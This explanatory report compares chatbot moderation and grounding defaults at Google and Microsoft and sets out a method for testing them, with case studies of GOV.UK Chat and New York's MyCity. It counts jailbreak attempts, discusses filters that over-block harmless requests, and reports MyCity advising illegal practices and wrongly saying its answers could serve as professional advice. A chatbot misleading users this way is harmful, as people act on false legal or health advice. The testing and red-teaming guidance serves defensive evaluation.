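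Agent Builder, a simpler tool for making agents inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, has changed in a similar way. itelio's *Agent Builder capabilities update* reproduces a Microsoft notice that new agents would start with their capabilities enabled from late August 2026. The notice doesn't list the capabilities, but it compares the result to the access that Microsoft 365 Copilot has.

Agent Builder offers a switch named "Only use specified sources". Microsoft's announcement, reposted by Ferreira, in *[Copilot Extensibility] New declarative agent control to prioritize agent knowledge sources*, describes the switch as a way to "discourage" answers from the model's own knowledge and lists it as off by default.

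Even when the switch is on, the agent can translate a phrase or do simple arithmetic from its training, and it uses the chosen sources only for questions that call for a search. Microsoft acknowledges that Agent Builder can't block general knowledge and recommends Copilot Studio to anyone who needs stricter control. But Microsoft doesn't guarantee that Copilot Studio will block general knowledge either.

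### The reasons vendors give

Vendors explain some of their defaults, usually in a sentence or less.

| Default or option | Vendor's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Gemini filters off (2024) | Developers can choose what suits their use |
| Gemini filters off (2026) | "the model's inherent safety" |
| Foundry filters on | "a responsible experience by default" |
| Permission to lift the Copilot Chat filter | Investigations, law enforcement, legal review and social work |
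| General knowledge in Copilot Studio | Answers to questions the deployer hasn't prepared for |
| Web Search in Copilot Studio | Better answers, based on current information |
| Agent Builder capabilities on | Simpler setup |

Google has given two different reasons. In 2024 it presented the change as a matter of choice, though Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick also mentioned that the new models were better at following instructions "while balancing safety". The later reason is a testable claim about the models themselves.

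Microsoft's reason for the Foundry default explains little, since Google could also describe its own default as responsible. Microsoft's description of Copilot Studio's levels doesn't explain why Microsoft chose High.

Vendors enable general knowledge and web search to make chatbots more useful. Microsoft points out that general knowledge saves deployers from writing a separate topic for every question customers might ask. It also advises them to evaluate the resulting information critically and consult other sources where necessary, but a customer asking about a medicine may not do this.

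### Why Google and Microsoft might differ

#### Safer models

Google's stated reason makes sense in principle. When a model refuses more harmful requests, the filter has fewer harmful answers to stop, but it blocks about as many harmless ones as before.

Suppose a chatbot receives 500 harmful messages and 99,500 harmless ones, and a hypothetical filter stops 70% of harmful answers and blocks 0.2% of harmless exchanges. In the tests described earlier, the stronger models gave harmful answers to about 6% of harmful requests, and a much weaker model did so for about 62%.

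| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers written | 30 | 310 |
| Harmful answers stopped | 21 | 217 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 199 | 199 |
| Harmless blocks per harmful answer stopped | 9.5 | 0.9 |

The same filter seems well worth using with the weaker model but may not be with the stronger one. If Gemini models improved enough between early and late 2024, Google's change would be reasonable even if its filter stayed the same. However, Google hasn't shown how good it thinks a model must be before the filter's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and a model that is safe on its own may be less safe once a deployer connects it to documents.

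This explanation alone doesn't explain why Google's and Microsoft's defaults differ. Foundry offers OpenAI's models, and the stronger models in these figures are OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. If safety training were reason enough to leave the filter off, Microsoft could have left it off for those models.

The range of models Microsoft offers may explain why it hasn't relaxed its default. The Foundry default applies to every model covered by Microsoft's policy except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Copilot Studio also runs models from several companies, and Microsoft warns that some carry a higher risk of producing harmful content. A single default has to be strict enough for the riskiest model. Google's default covers only its Gemini models, and Google ties each version of its filter to a version of the model, so it can relax the default for one generation at a time.

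This explanation is an inference, since neither company gives it as a reason. Microsoft could set a separate default for each model, so the range of models makes a strict default convenient but not necessary.

#### The audience

A vendor doesn't know who will use a deployer's chatbot. Copilot Studio is for people with little or no programming experience, who may publish an agent on a public website without opening the moderation menu. A strict default protects the agent's users. Developers who use the Gemini API are more likely to know that the filter exists and to add their own protections.

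That could explain the difference between Copilot Studio and the Gemini API. It doesn't explain Foundry, which is also for developers but blocks by default, or Copilot Chat, whose users are an organisation's own staff.

Google's advice to deployers is stricter than its default. In its cloud platform's safety guide, Google recommends the default settings for workflows "where no malicious input is expected" and the configurable filters as a base level of safety for public-facing applications. An online pharmacy can't assume that every customer means well, so if it built its chatbot on Gemini and left the filters off, it would be using settings that Google recommends for a different purpose.

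#### Complaints about over-blocking

*Google's New Gemini AI Models are Faster, Cheaper, and More Powerful*, published by Maginative, reported that Google changed its filters in response to developer feedback. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick mention such feedback when they explain why the models' answers became shorter, but not when they explain the filters.

Some developers welcomed the change. In the forum thread *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*, one user called it handy for people who didn't want to spend thousands or submit exception requests "simply to get around a poor moderator". One user's comment doesn't show why Google made the change, but the complaint is believable given how often filters block harmless text.

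Microsoft's customers complain too, as in the case of the psychiatrist's transcription product. If complaints explain the difference in defaults, Google must have received more of them or given them more weight, and there's no public evidence of either.

#### Delay and cost

Running a filter takes time and computing power, but by Google's account, cost and delay are weak explanations for turning off its built-in filters. The drawbacks Google lists for these filters are wrongful blocks, missed harm and limited customisation. It lists cost or delay only for several optional protections, such as having a second Gemini model review each answer.

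#### Visible and invisible mistakes

One harmful answer can become a news story, as Grok's antisemitic posts did in 2025, but a customer who gets no answer usually leaves. Most of the blocked conversations in the live traffic that Hu and colleagues replayed appeared to have begun with a harmless message. Those conversations won't make the news, even if they outnumber the harmful ones the filter stopped.

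No vendor gives this as a reason, but it would encourage any company to filter too strictly. The incentive may be weaker for Google's API business, because developers see an error code for every block and can count them. In Copilot Studio, deployers may not find out that moderation stopped an answer unless they have set up extra logging. But Foundry reports blocks to developers just as the Gemini API does, so this explanation doesn't account for their different defaults either.

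The visibility of failures may better explain why Microsoft is strict about harm and lenient about grounding. A hateful answer from a Copilot Studio agent would embarrass Microsoft as well as the deployer, whereas a wrong opening time mostly embarrasses the pharmacy and may go unnoticed until a customer arrives to find it closed. An agent that declines the first three questions in a demonstration also looks broken, so the organisation might not buy it.

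### Liability

A company has a reason to choose cautious settings if a court is likely to hold it responsible for what a chatbot writes. But the best-known ruling so far on a wrong chatbot answer was against a deployer, not a vendor.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt had asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount later, and Air Canada refused.

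Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

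A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The reasoning still matters to deployers because the tribunal didn't accept the chatbot's link to the correct policy as a defence. A pharmacy couldn't safely assume that linking to the right leaflet would excuse a chatbot that gave the wrong dose. A harm filter would have passed the airline chatbot's answer, but a groundedness check might have caught the error if the chatbot had used retrieval, since the linked page contradicted the answer.

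A Georgia court reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. The two cases involve different areas of law, but they suggest that a general-purpose chatbot with clear warnings may be easier to defend than a company's chatbot answering questions about the company's rules.

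Lawsuits over harmful conversations are more relevant to moderation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict on liability. Like the suits against OpenAI, the case concerned a company that ran its own chatbot, so it doesn't establish what duty a platform has when another organisation configures the filter.

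Microsoft puts much of the responsibility on its customers. It tells organisations that use Copilot Studio to assess their own legal duties, and its older Azure guide makes them responsible for keeping their applications within its code of conduct. Liability should therefore affect Microsoft's defaults less, though a contract with a customer doesn't stop an injured third party from suing Microsoft.

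Copyright is the clearest case of liability affecting a setting. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output. According to the older Azure guide, customers must keep some checks on in certain situations to retain this cover. Microsoft later turned on the checks for protected material by default, which is consistent with an interest in limiting its liability, although it doesn't give that as the reason.

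Liability doesn't explain the lenient grounding defaults. After *Moffatt*, a deployer might well want grounded-only mode from the start, because the deployer pays for a wrong answer. The vendor chooses the default but doesn't bear most of that cost. Liability also doesn't easily explain why Google and Microsoft filter differently, since both sell to businesses in the same countries and face much the same courts.

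### Regulation

Recent laws regulate some chatbots directly, but the main ones don't prescribe a moderation level.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Their operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Operators decide how to prevent the content, and referring users to a hotline requires different software from setting a stricter moderation threshold. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot.

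From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Copilot Studio's default greeting tells users that the agent sometimes uses AI to answer questions. The Act's disclosure requirement doesn't cover harm filters, so a chatbot could meet it with all of them off.

These laws can't be the original cause of Microsoft's filter settings, because the medium threshold was in place by about 2024, before either duty applied. The laws also apply to Google. Microsoft may have expected stricter rules and prepared for them, but Google turned its filters off despite the same expectation.

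Having Web Search on by default also raises a data-protection problem. Copilot Studio sends its rewritten search queries to Microsoft's Bing. According to Microsoft, its usual data-protection agreement for business customers doesn't cover these queries, which fall under its general privacy statement instead. The queries carry no customer ID and don't include the whole conversation, but they can cross national borders. A pharmacy would need to consider this before leaving Web Search on, because its customers ask about their health. Administrators can switch it off for the whole organisation.

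### Access tiers

A vendor can keep strict safeguards for the public and loosen them for users it has vetted.

In November 2026, Anthropic released two products with different defaults. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

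An application process suits subjects where the same request can be legitimate or dangerous depending on who makes it. A security engineer and a criminal might ask how to exploit a software flaw in exactly the same words. A filter that checks only the wording will treat the two requests alike, whereas an application provides information that isn't in the message.

Vetting also increases the share of blocks that are wrong. With the invented strict filter from earlier, 14% of blocks were correct when one message in 200 was harmful. If vetting reduces the harmful share to one in 20,000, only about one block in 630 is correct, and nearly all the rest interrupt legitimate work. A looser setting for the vetted group then reduces safety only slightly, provided that the vetting works and nobody steals an approved account.

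Microsoft also uses tiers, but who makes the decision depends on the product. In Foundry, Microsoft approves customers who want the filters off. In Copilot Chat, the customer's administrator chooses which users qualify. An employer knows which of its staff review evidence for a court case, so it can judge their need better than Microsoft could. But it has less reason than Microsoft to worry about misuse that harms people outside the organisation, which may be why Microsoft doesn't let administrators change some protections, such as those on biosecurity.

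People who have a good reason for access but no suitable employer lose out under any of these systems. A student learning computer security or a small charity may not qualify for Mythos 5.2, and would have to accept whatever Fable 5.2 blocks. Tiers for cybersecurity and biology also don't help a pharmacy whose customers ask about overdoses, because those questions fall under the ordinary self-harm filter and the pharmacy can't vet every customer.

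### How often deployers change the defaults

No vendor appears to publish figures on how many deployers change their moderation or grounding settings, so it's hard to know how much the defaults matter. A poor default adds a few minutes of work if nearly every deployer adjusts the settings, but if hardly any do, Microsoft and Google are effectively choosing the moderation level for most of the chatbots built on their platforms.

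There are only scattered examples. Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training unit on generative answers, tells learners to set moderation to Medium, below the default of High, without explaining why. Anyone who keeps the agent from this exercise has a looser filter than the default. People who complain on forums have often already changed their settings, but they may not be typical, since people with no complaint seldom post.

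Vendors are also giving deployers more settings to change. In a notice reposted by itelio, Microsoft announced that deployers could adjust the moderation level for individual AI prompts in Copilot Studio from the end of January 2026. It warned that a higher level may produce fewer responses.

Even a count of changed settings wouldn't fully show what deployers want. An agent still set to High might belong to a team that compared every level and preferred High, or to a team that never opened the settings menu.

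## How can a deployer choose and test settings for a particular chatbot?

A deployer can choose settings by running the same questions through the chatbot under several configurations and comparing the answers. The questions should include some the chatbot should answer and some it shouldn't, because ordinary questions alone reveal little about over-blocking, guessing or harm. A few hundred questions can be enough to expose a badly chosen setting, but not to rule out a rare harm. How the deployer counts the results also matters. New York City reported a higher accuracy rate for its MyCity chatbot than the British government reports for GOV.UK Chat, yet MyCity had advised businesses to break the law.

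### Choosing the questions

A deployer can start by writing down who will use the chatbot and the worst errors it could plausibly make. The online pharmacy's chatbot might give a parent the adult dose for a child, or give no reply to someone who has taken an overdose. A harm filter would not catch the wrong dose and might cause the failure to reply, so the pharmacy has to test both its moderation and grounding settings.

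The test then needs four groups of questions:

| Group | Example for the pharmacy | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions that the sources cover | "how many paracetamol can i take a day" | A correct answer with a citation that supports it |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | "my toddler swallowed one of my tablets" | Urgent, useful advice |
| Questions outside the sources | "are you open on the bank holiday" | A decline, ideally with a phone number |
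| Plainly harmful requests | A request for help poisoning a relative | A refusal or a block |

The deployer can take real questions from emails, call notes or the website's search box, and should leave the typing errors in. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how MyCity gave no useful reply when auditors asked about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed answer when they wrote "5 year old kid". Microsoft warns that its agents may also struggle with calculations, comparisons and words like "latest" or "cheapest", so the pharmacy should include a few questions that involve these.

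A new chatbot has no past messages to test with. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, when they generated 22,066 questions and answers from GOV.UK, the British government's website. Questions written by language models tend to be stiff and full of keywords, so the researchers had a model imitate the style of posts on Reddit and other forums. They also gave each imagined questioner an age group, income, level of education and part of the UK.

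Those details can change the right answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

The deployer should write the expected outcome beside each question before the test, since a fluent wrong answer is easy to excuse afterwards. It also helps to set some questions aside while adjusting the settings. If the pharmacy rewrites its instructions until the chatbot passes every test question, only unused questions can show whether the chatbot has improved generally or only on the test.

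### Running the four configurations

The deployer picks the strictest and loosest moderation levels it would consider, then runs every question twice at each level, once with ungrounded answers allowed and once with them disallowed. It keeps the model, instructions, documents and Web Search setting the same throughout.

Two behaviors in Copilot Studio can make test results misleading. A topic's own moderation level overrides the agent's, so the deployer could switch the agent from strict to loose and see no change in that topic. Microsoft also lists a known issue in which a published agent may use unpublished changes to a source in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, so the deployer should make sure the documents aren't edited during the test.

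The tester assigns each answer one of five outcomes: correct, wrong, blocked, refused or declined. The tester also records whether the answer was harmful and opens the cited link to check whether it supports the answer. These two notes are separate from the outcome because a correct answer can cite the wrong page, and a wrong answer can match its source. If the chatbot asks a clarifying question, the tester should reply and record what happens next.

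A deployer needs to decide before testing how to score partly correct answers. The team behind GOV.UK Chat counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the chatbot's "inaccurate" answers address only part of the question. Counting those answers as accurate would give the same chatbot a higher accuracy figure.

Deployers should test the most important questions more than once. When the New York auditors asked MyCity about disposing of business rubbish, it replied that it had no information, but when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Each repeat should start a new conversation, because earlier messages can change the search. The government's guide *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear their chats when they change the subject, which it says makes answers more accurate. A few tests should still include follow-up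 questions, since customers ask them.

Testing four configurations with several repeats produces thousands of answers. An automatic judge can sort them first, but people should read every answer marked harmful, a sample of the rest, and the questions whose outcome changed between configurations.

### Finding the faulty layer

A single missing answer is hard to explain. The same question under four configurations is much easier to diagnose.

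| Pattern | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| No answer at the strict level, a good answer at the loose one | Harm filter | A looser level |
| A polite refusal at both levels | Instructions or the model's training | New instructions, then another model |
| A covered question gets a decline | Search or file access | Permissions, file format, clearer headings |
| A wrong answer that matches an unsuitable page | Search | Removing or relabelling similar documents |
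| A wrong answer that matches the right page | The document | Correcting the page |
| A wrong answer that the cited page contradicts | The model | A groundedness check or another model |
| Guesses outside the sources, even in grounded-only mode | Training knowledge leaking in | Stricter instructions, a groundedness check |

Allowing ungrounded answers can hide a broken search. Suppose the chatbot declines a question about paracetamol in grounded-only mode, although the leaflet covers it, and answers correctly once ungrounded answers are allowed. The score improves, but the chatbot is probably answering from its training and still can't find the leaflet. It will get a question wrong if only the leaflet has the answer. Testing in grounded-only mode is therefore worthwhile even for a deployer who doesn't plan to use it.

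In Copilot Studio, the activity map, a diagram of the steps an agent took, can also help locate a failure. In a Microsoft training exercise, the map shows no steps when the filter stops the user's message. If the map shows a search, the failure occurred after the filter checked that message.

Repeating a question can help a deployer narrow down why a chatbot failed to answer it. When asked about rubbish disposal, MyCity first replied that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, but on the second attempt it gave a detailed answer. This showed that the information was available and the question was within its scope. The fault was more likely in how the system classified the question or searched for the answer, so uploading more documents wouldn't have fixed it.

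#### Changing one topic or the whole chatbot

If most of the failures concern one subject, a setting for that subject is usually better than a change to the general level. Suppose 18 of the pharmacy's 20 wrongful blocks concern overdoses. Loosening the general level would fix them, but it would also loosen the filter for insults and sexual messages, which was working well. If the wrongful blocks are spread across many subjects, separate exceptions become hard to maintain, and the general level is probably wrong.

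A topic setting works only when the question reaches the topic, so the pharmacy should test it with several wordings, including some that never use the word "overdose". If the filter stops a message before any topic starts, the topic's looser level may never take effect. The looser level also applies to everyone who reaches the topic, so some of the harmful requests in the test should be about overdoses.

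### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the chatbot gives no harmful answer in 300 independent trials. If its true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of such a clean result would be:

(1 − p)^300

A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, and a higher failure rate makes that chance smaller. A deployer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other large numbers of trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

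| Independent trials, none harmful | Rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same request are not. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 answers but may reveal little more than running each once, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

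The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's safeguards stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in its two public pilots. By the rule above, fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts would succeed. More skilful attackers could do better, and an attempt that succeeded unnoticed wouldn't be in the count.

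If all 300 trials were harmful requests, the 1% applies only to harmful requests. If one message in 200 is harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, that means fewer than one harmful answer per 20,000 messages. A chatbot that handles a million messages a year could still give up to 50 harmful answers.

One harmful answer in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The deployer may fix the cause but then has to test with new requests, because dropping the request that failed and reporting 299 clean trials would be cheating.

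Accuracy figures are uncertain too. If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could easily be between 83% and 94%. Comparing two configurations is more precise because both answer the same questions, so the deployer can look only at the questions whose outcome changed. If ten changed, eight for the better and two for the worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. If 40 changed and 32 of them improved, a split that uneven would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

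### Three chatbots, three choices

The following chatbots and results are invented.

#### A benefits office

A council's chatbot answers questions from people claiming benefits. The worst error it is likely to make is telling someone who qualifies for a payment that they don't. The person may never apply, and nobody may ever discover the mistake. The council runs 700 questions under the four configurations.

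| | Strict, grounded-only | Loose, grounded-only | Strict, ungrounded allowed | Loose, ungrounded allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered questions answered correctly (of 200) | 164 | 170 | 168 | 174 |
| Sensitive questions blocked (of 100) | 21 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Outside questions answered correctly (of 100) | 2 | 2 | 24 | 25 |
| Outside questions answered wrongly (of 100) | 8 | 9 | 37 | 41 |
| Harmful answers (of 300 requests) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

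Loose moderation lets through 18 more sensitive questions, such as "my husband hits me, can I claim on my own?" It also adds one harmful answer, too few to show a real difference in the rate of harmful answers. The council should read that answer before deciding. If it came from one identifiable subject, a stricter setting for that subject could deal with it.

With loose moderation, allowing ungrounded answers adds 27 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. If the number of wrong answers to covered questions stays about the same, the change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a correct one does good. That is unlikely for benefits advice. The council should choose loose moderation and grounded-only mode, switch Web Search off, and give the caseworkers' phone number whenever the chatbot declines to answer.

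#### A hospital's clinical assistant

A hospital's assistant summarises patient notes for doctors and nurses and answers questions from the hospital's own guidelines. It could give a wrong dose, or leave a suicide attempt out of a summary because a filter blocked the note. Only staff can log in, so harmful requests are rare and most blocks would be mistakes. The hospital should use the loosest moderation its vendor permits and apply for an exemption if that setting still blocks clinical notes. The test should include notes with phrases like "denies suicidal thoughts", which filters have blocked before.

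Grounded-only mode with a groundedness check suits the guideline questions, because an invented dose could kill someone, while a doctor who gets no answer can check the original guideline in a minute. But Copilot Studio doesn't count pasted text as a source, so grounded-only mode could block a summary of a note that a nurse pastes into the chat. The hospital could connect the records as a source or build a separate agent for summaries. It shouldn't allow ungrounded answers for everything just to make summaries work.

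These choices depend on who the users are. If the hospital opened the assistant to patients, it would have to test again with patients' questions and probably choose a stricter level.

#### A fiction-writing tool

Novelists want a writing tool to make things up, which grounded-only mode would prevent. The company should therefore allow ungrounded answers and can drop the citation check from its test. The largest group in the test becomes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a murder told by the killer, a racist character's speech, or a suicide note that moves the plot.

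For a fiction-writing chatbot used by adults, loose moderation of violence makes sense. The worst errors would be producing sexual content about children or giving working weapon instructions because a user asked for them as part of a thriller scene. Loosening the violence setting shouldn't loosen the others, so a product with a separate threshold for each category, such as Foundry or Gemini, fits better than one with a single scale. The harmful requests in the test should include many that seek dangerous content under the guise of fiction. If teenagers use the tool, the company needs a stricter setting for sexual content and a separate test.

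Some writers will also ask for facts, such as what a Victorian policeman carried. A research topic with search and citations would serve them without restricting the rest of the tool.

### Testing again after a change

Switching to a new model can change which requests a chatbot refuses, how often it guesses and how it uses documents, even if every setting stays the same. The existing moderation level may be too loose if the old model refused more risky requests on its own, or may block far more than necessary if it refused fewer. Vendors also change their default settings.

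The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record for GOV.UK Chat, lists the exact version of the Claude model in use in October 2025 and says the team constantly monitors for updates that might affect performance. Fixing the version lets a deployer choose when to retest, until the vendor withdraws the old model.

Documents change more often than models. GOV.UK Chat's collection held about 100,000 pages in 2025, and the number changed daily. The test's expected answers also need updating, since a new benefit rate can make last year's correct answer wrong. A practical routine is to run a small set of questions every week and the full test after any change to the model, filter, instructions or main documents.

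### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using only guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website, opened the chatbot to the public gradually. Government Digital Service (2024) reported that nearly 70% of users in a late 2023 test found its answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of what the site required. Two larger pilots followed, first on the web, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and then in an app, where 641 people asked 2,670.

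The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, it answers about 79% of those questions accurately and 9% inaccurately, and leaves 12% unanswered.

The team accepts those missing answers on purpose. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) says that giving no answer, or a partial answer with its limits stated, is better than giving a misleading one. Before the chatbot searches, a language model sorts each message into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer. The chatbot can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, a feature the team added after some poorly worded questions went unanswered in the web pilot. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot answers that part and links to the closest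 guidance. Each answer goes through a separate check before the user sees it.

By contrast, when Majithia and colleagues put their GOV.UK questions to 11 general-purpose models without supplying the pages, none declined more than 1.6% of the time. Answering wasn't wrong in itself, since GOV.UK had the answer to every question, but accuracy varied so widely from question to question that declining would sometimes have been better.

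GOV.UK Chat still makes mistakes that its sources should prevent. LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance, tested it in May 2026 and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, although such gifts can be taxable. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension must repay a heating payment, it began with a confident "No". The rule depends on total income, but the chatbot mentioned the income threshold only later in its answer. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90%, but its sample was small and covered only tax, so both figures could be right.

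The chatbot became available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and it was performing as well as it had in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental in August.

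### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched its chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. Reporters soon found that it told users that illegal practices were allowed. It said businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

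It isn't clear why official sources didn't prevent this. The model may have drawn on its training when it answered the question about cash. Businesses in much of the US may refuse cash, but a 2020 New York City law forbids it, and a model that relied on its training would probably give the general American rule. The search could also have returned the wrong page. Whatever the cause, a test with 50 common legal questions and their correct answers would probably have exposed the problem before launch.

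The city responded with stronger warnings. The chatbot's page told visitors not to use its responses as professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used that way, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

In late 2025 New York City claimed that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The City Comptroller's auditors found that the city had left some questions out of its calculation. With those included, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The city also left out answers it had labelled "Room for Improvement".

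The city and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. Users had asked more than 2,200 questions over two months and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The city divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2.25%, while the auditors divided them by rated responses and got 71%. The city's method counts unrated answers as satisfactory, but the auditors' figure probably overstates dissatisfaction, since annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating.

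The city had also reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it hadn't answered 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. Those 48 may not be typical, so this doesn't show that the chatbot failed to answer half of all questions. But an accuracy rate based only on the answers given would leave out all 23.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

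Both governments built their chatbots on official pages and told users to check the answers. They differed most clearly in their testing. When GOV.UK Chat's accuracy fell short in 2023, the British team kept it from the general public for more than two years. New York released MyCity as a test version and left it online for more than two years, with no plans to end the testing phase. The only record the city could give auditors of a test of the chatbot's weaknesses was a one-page summary from 2023.
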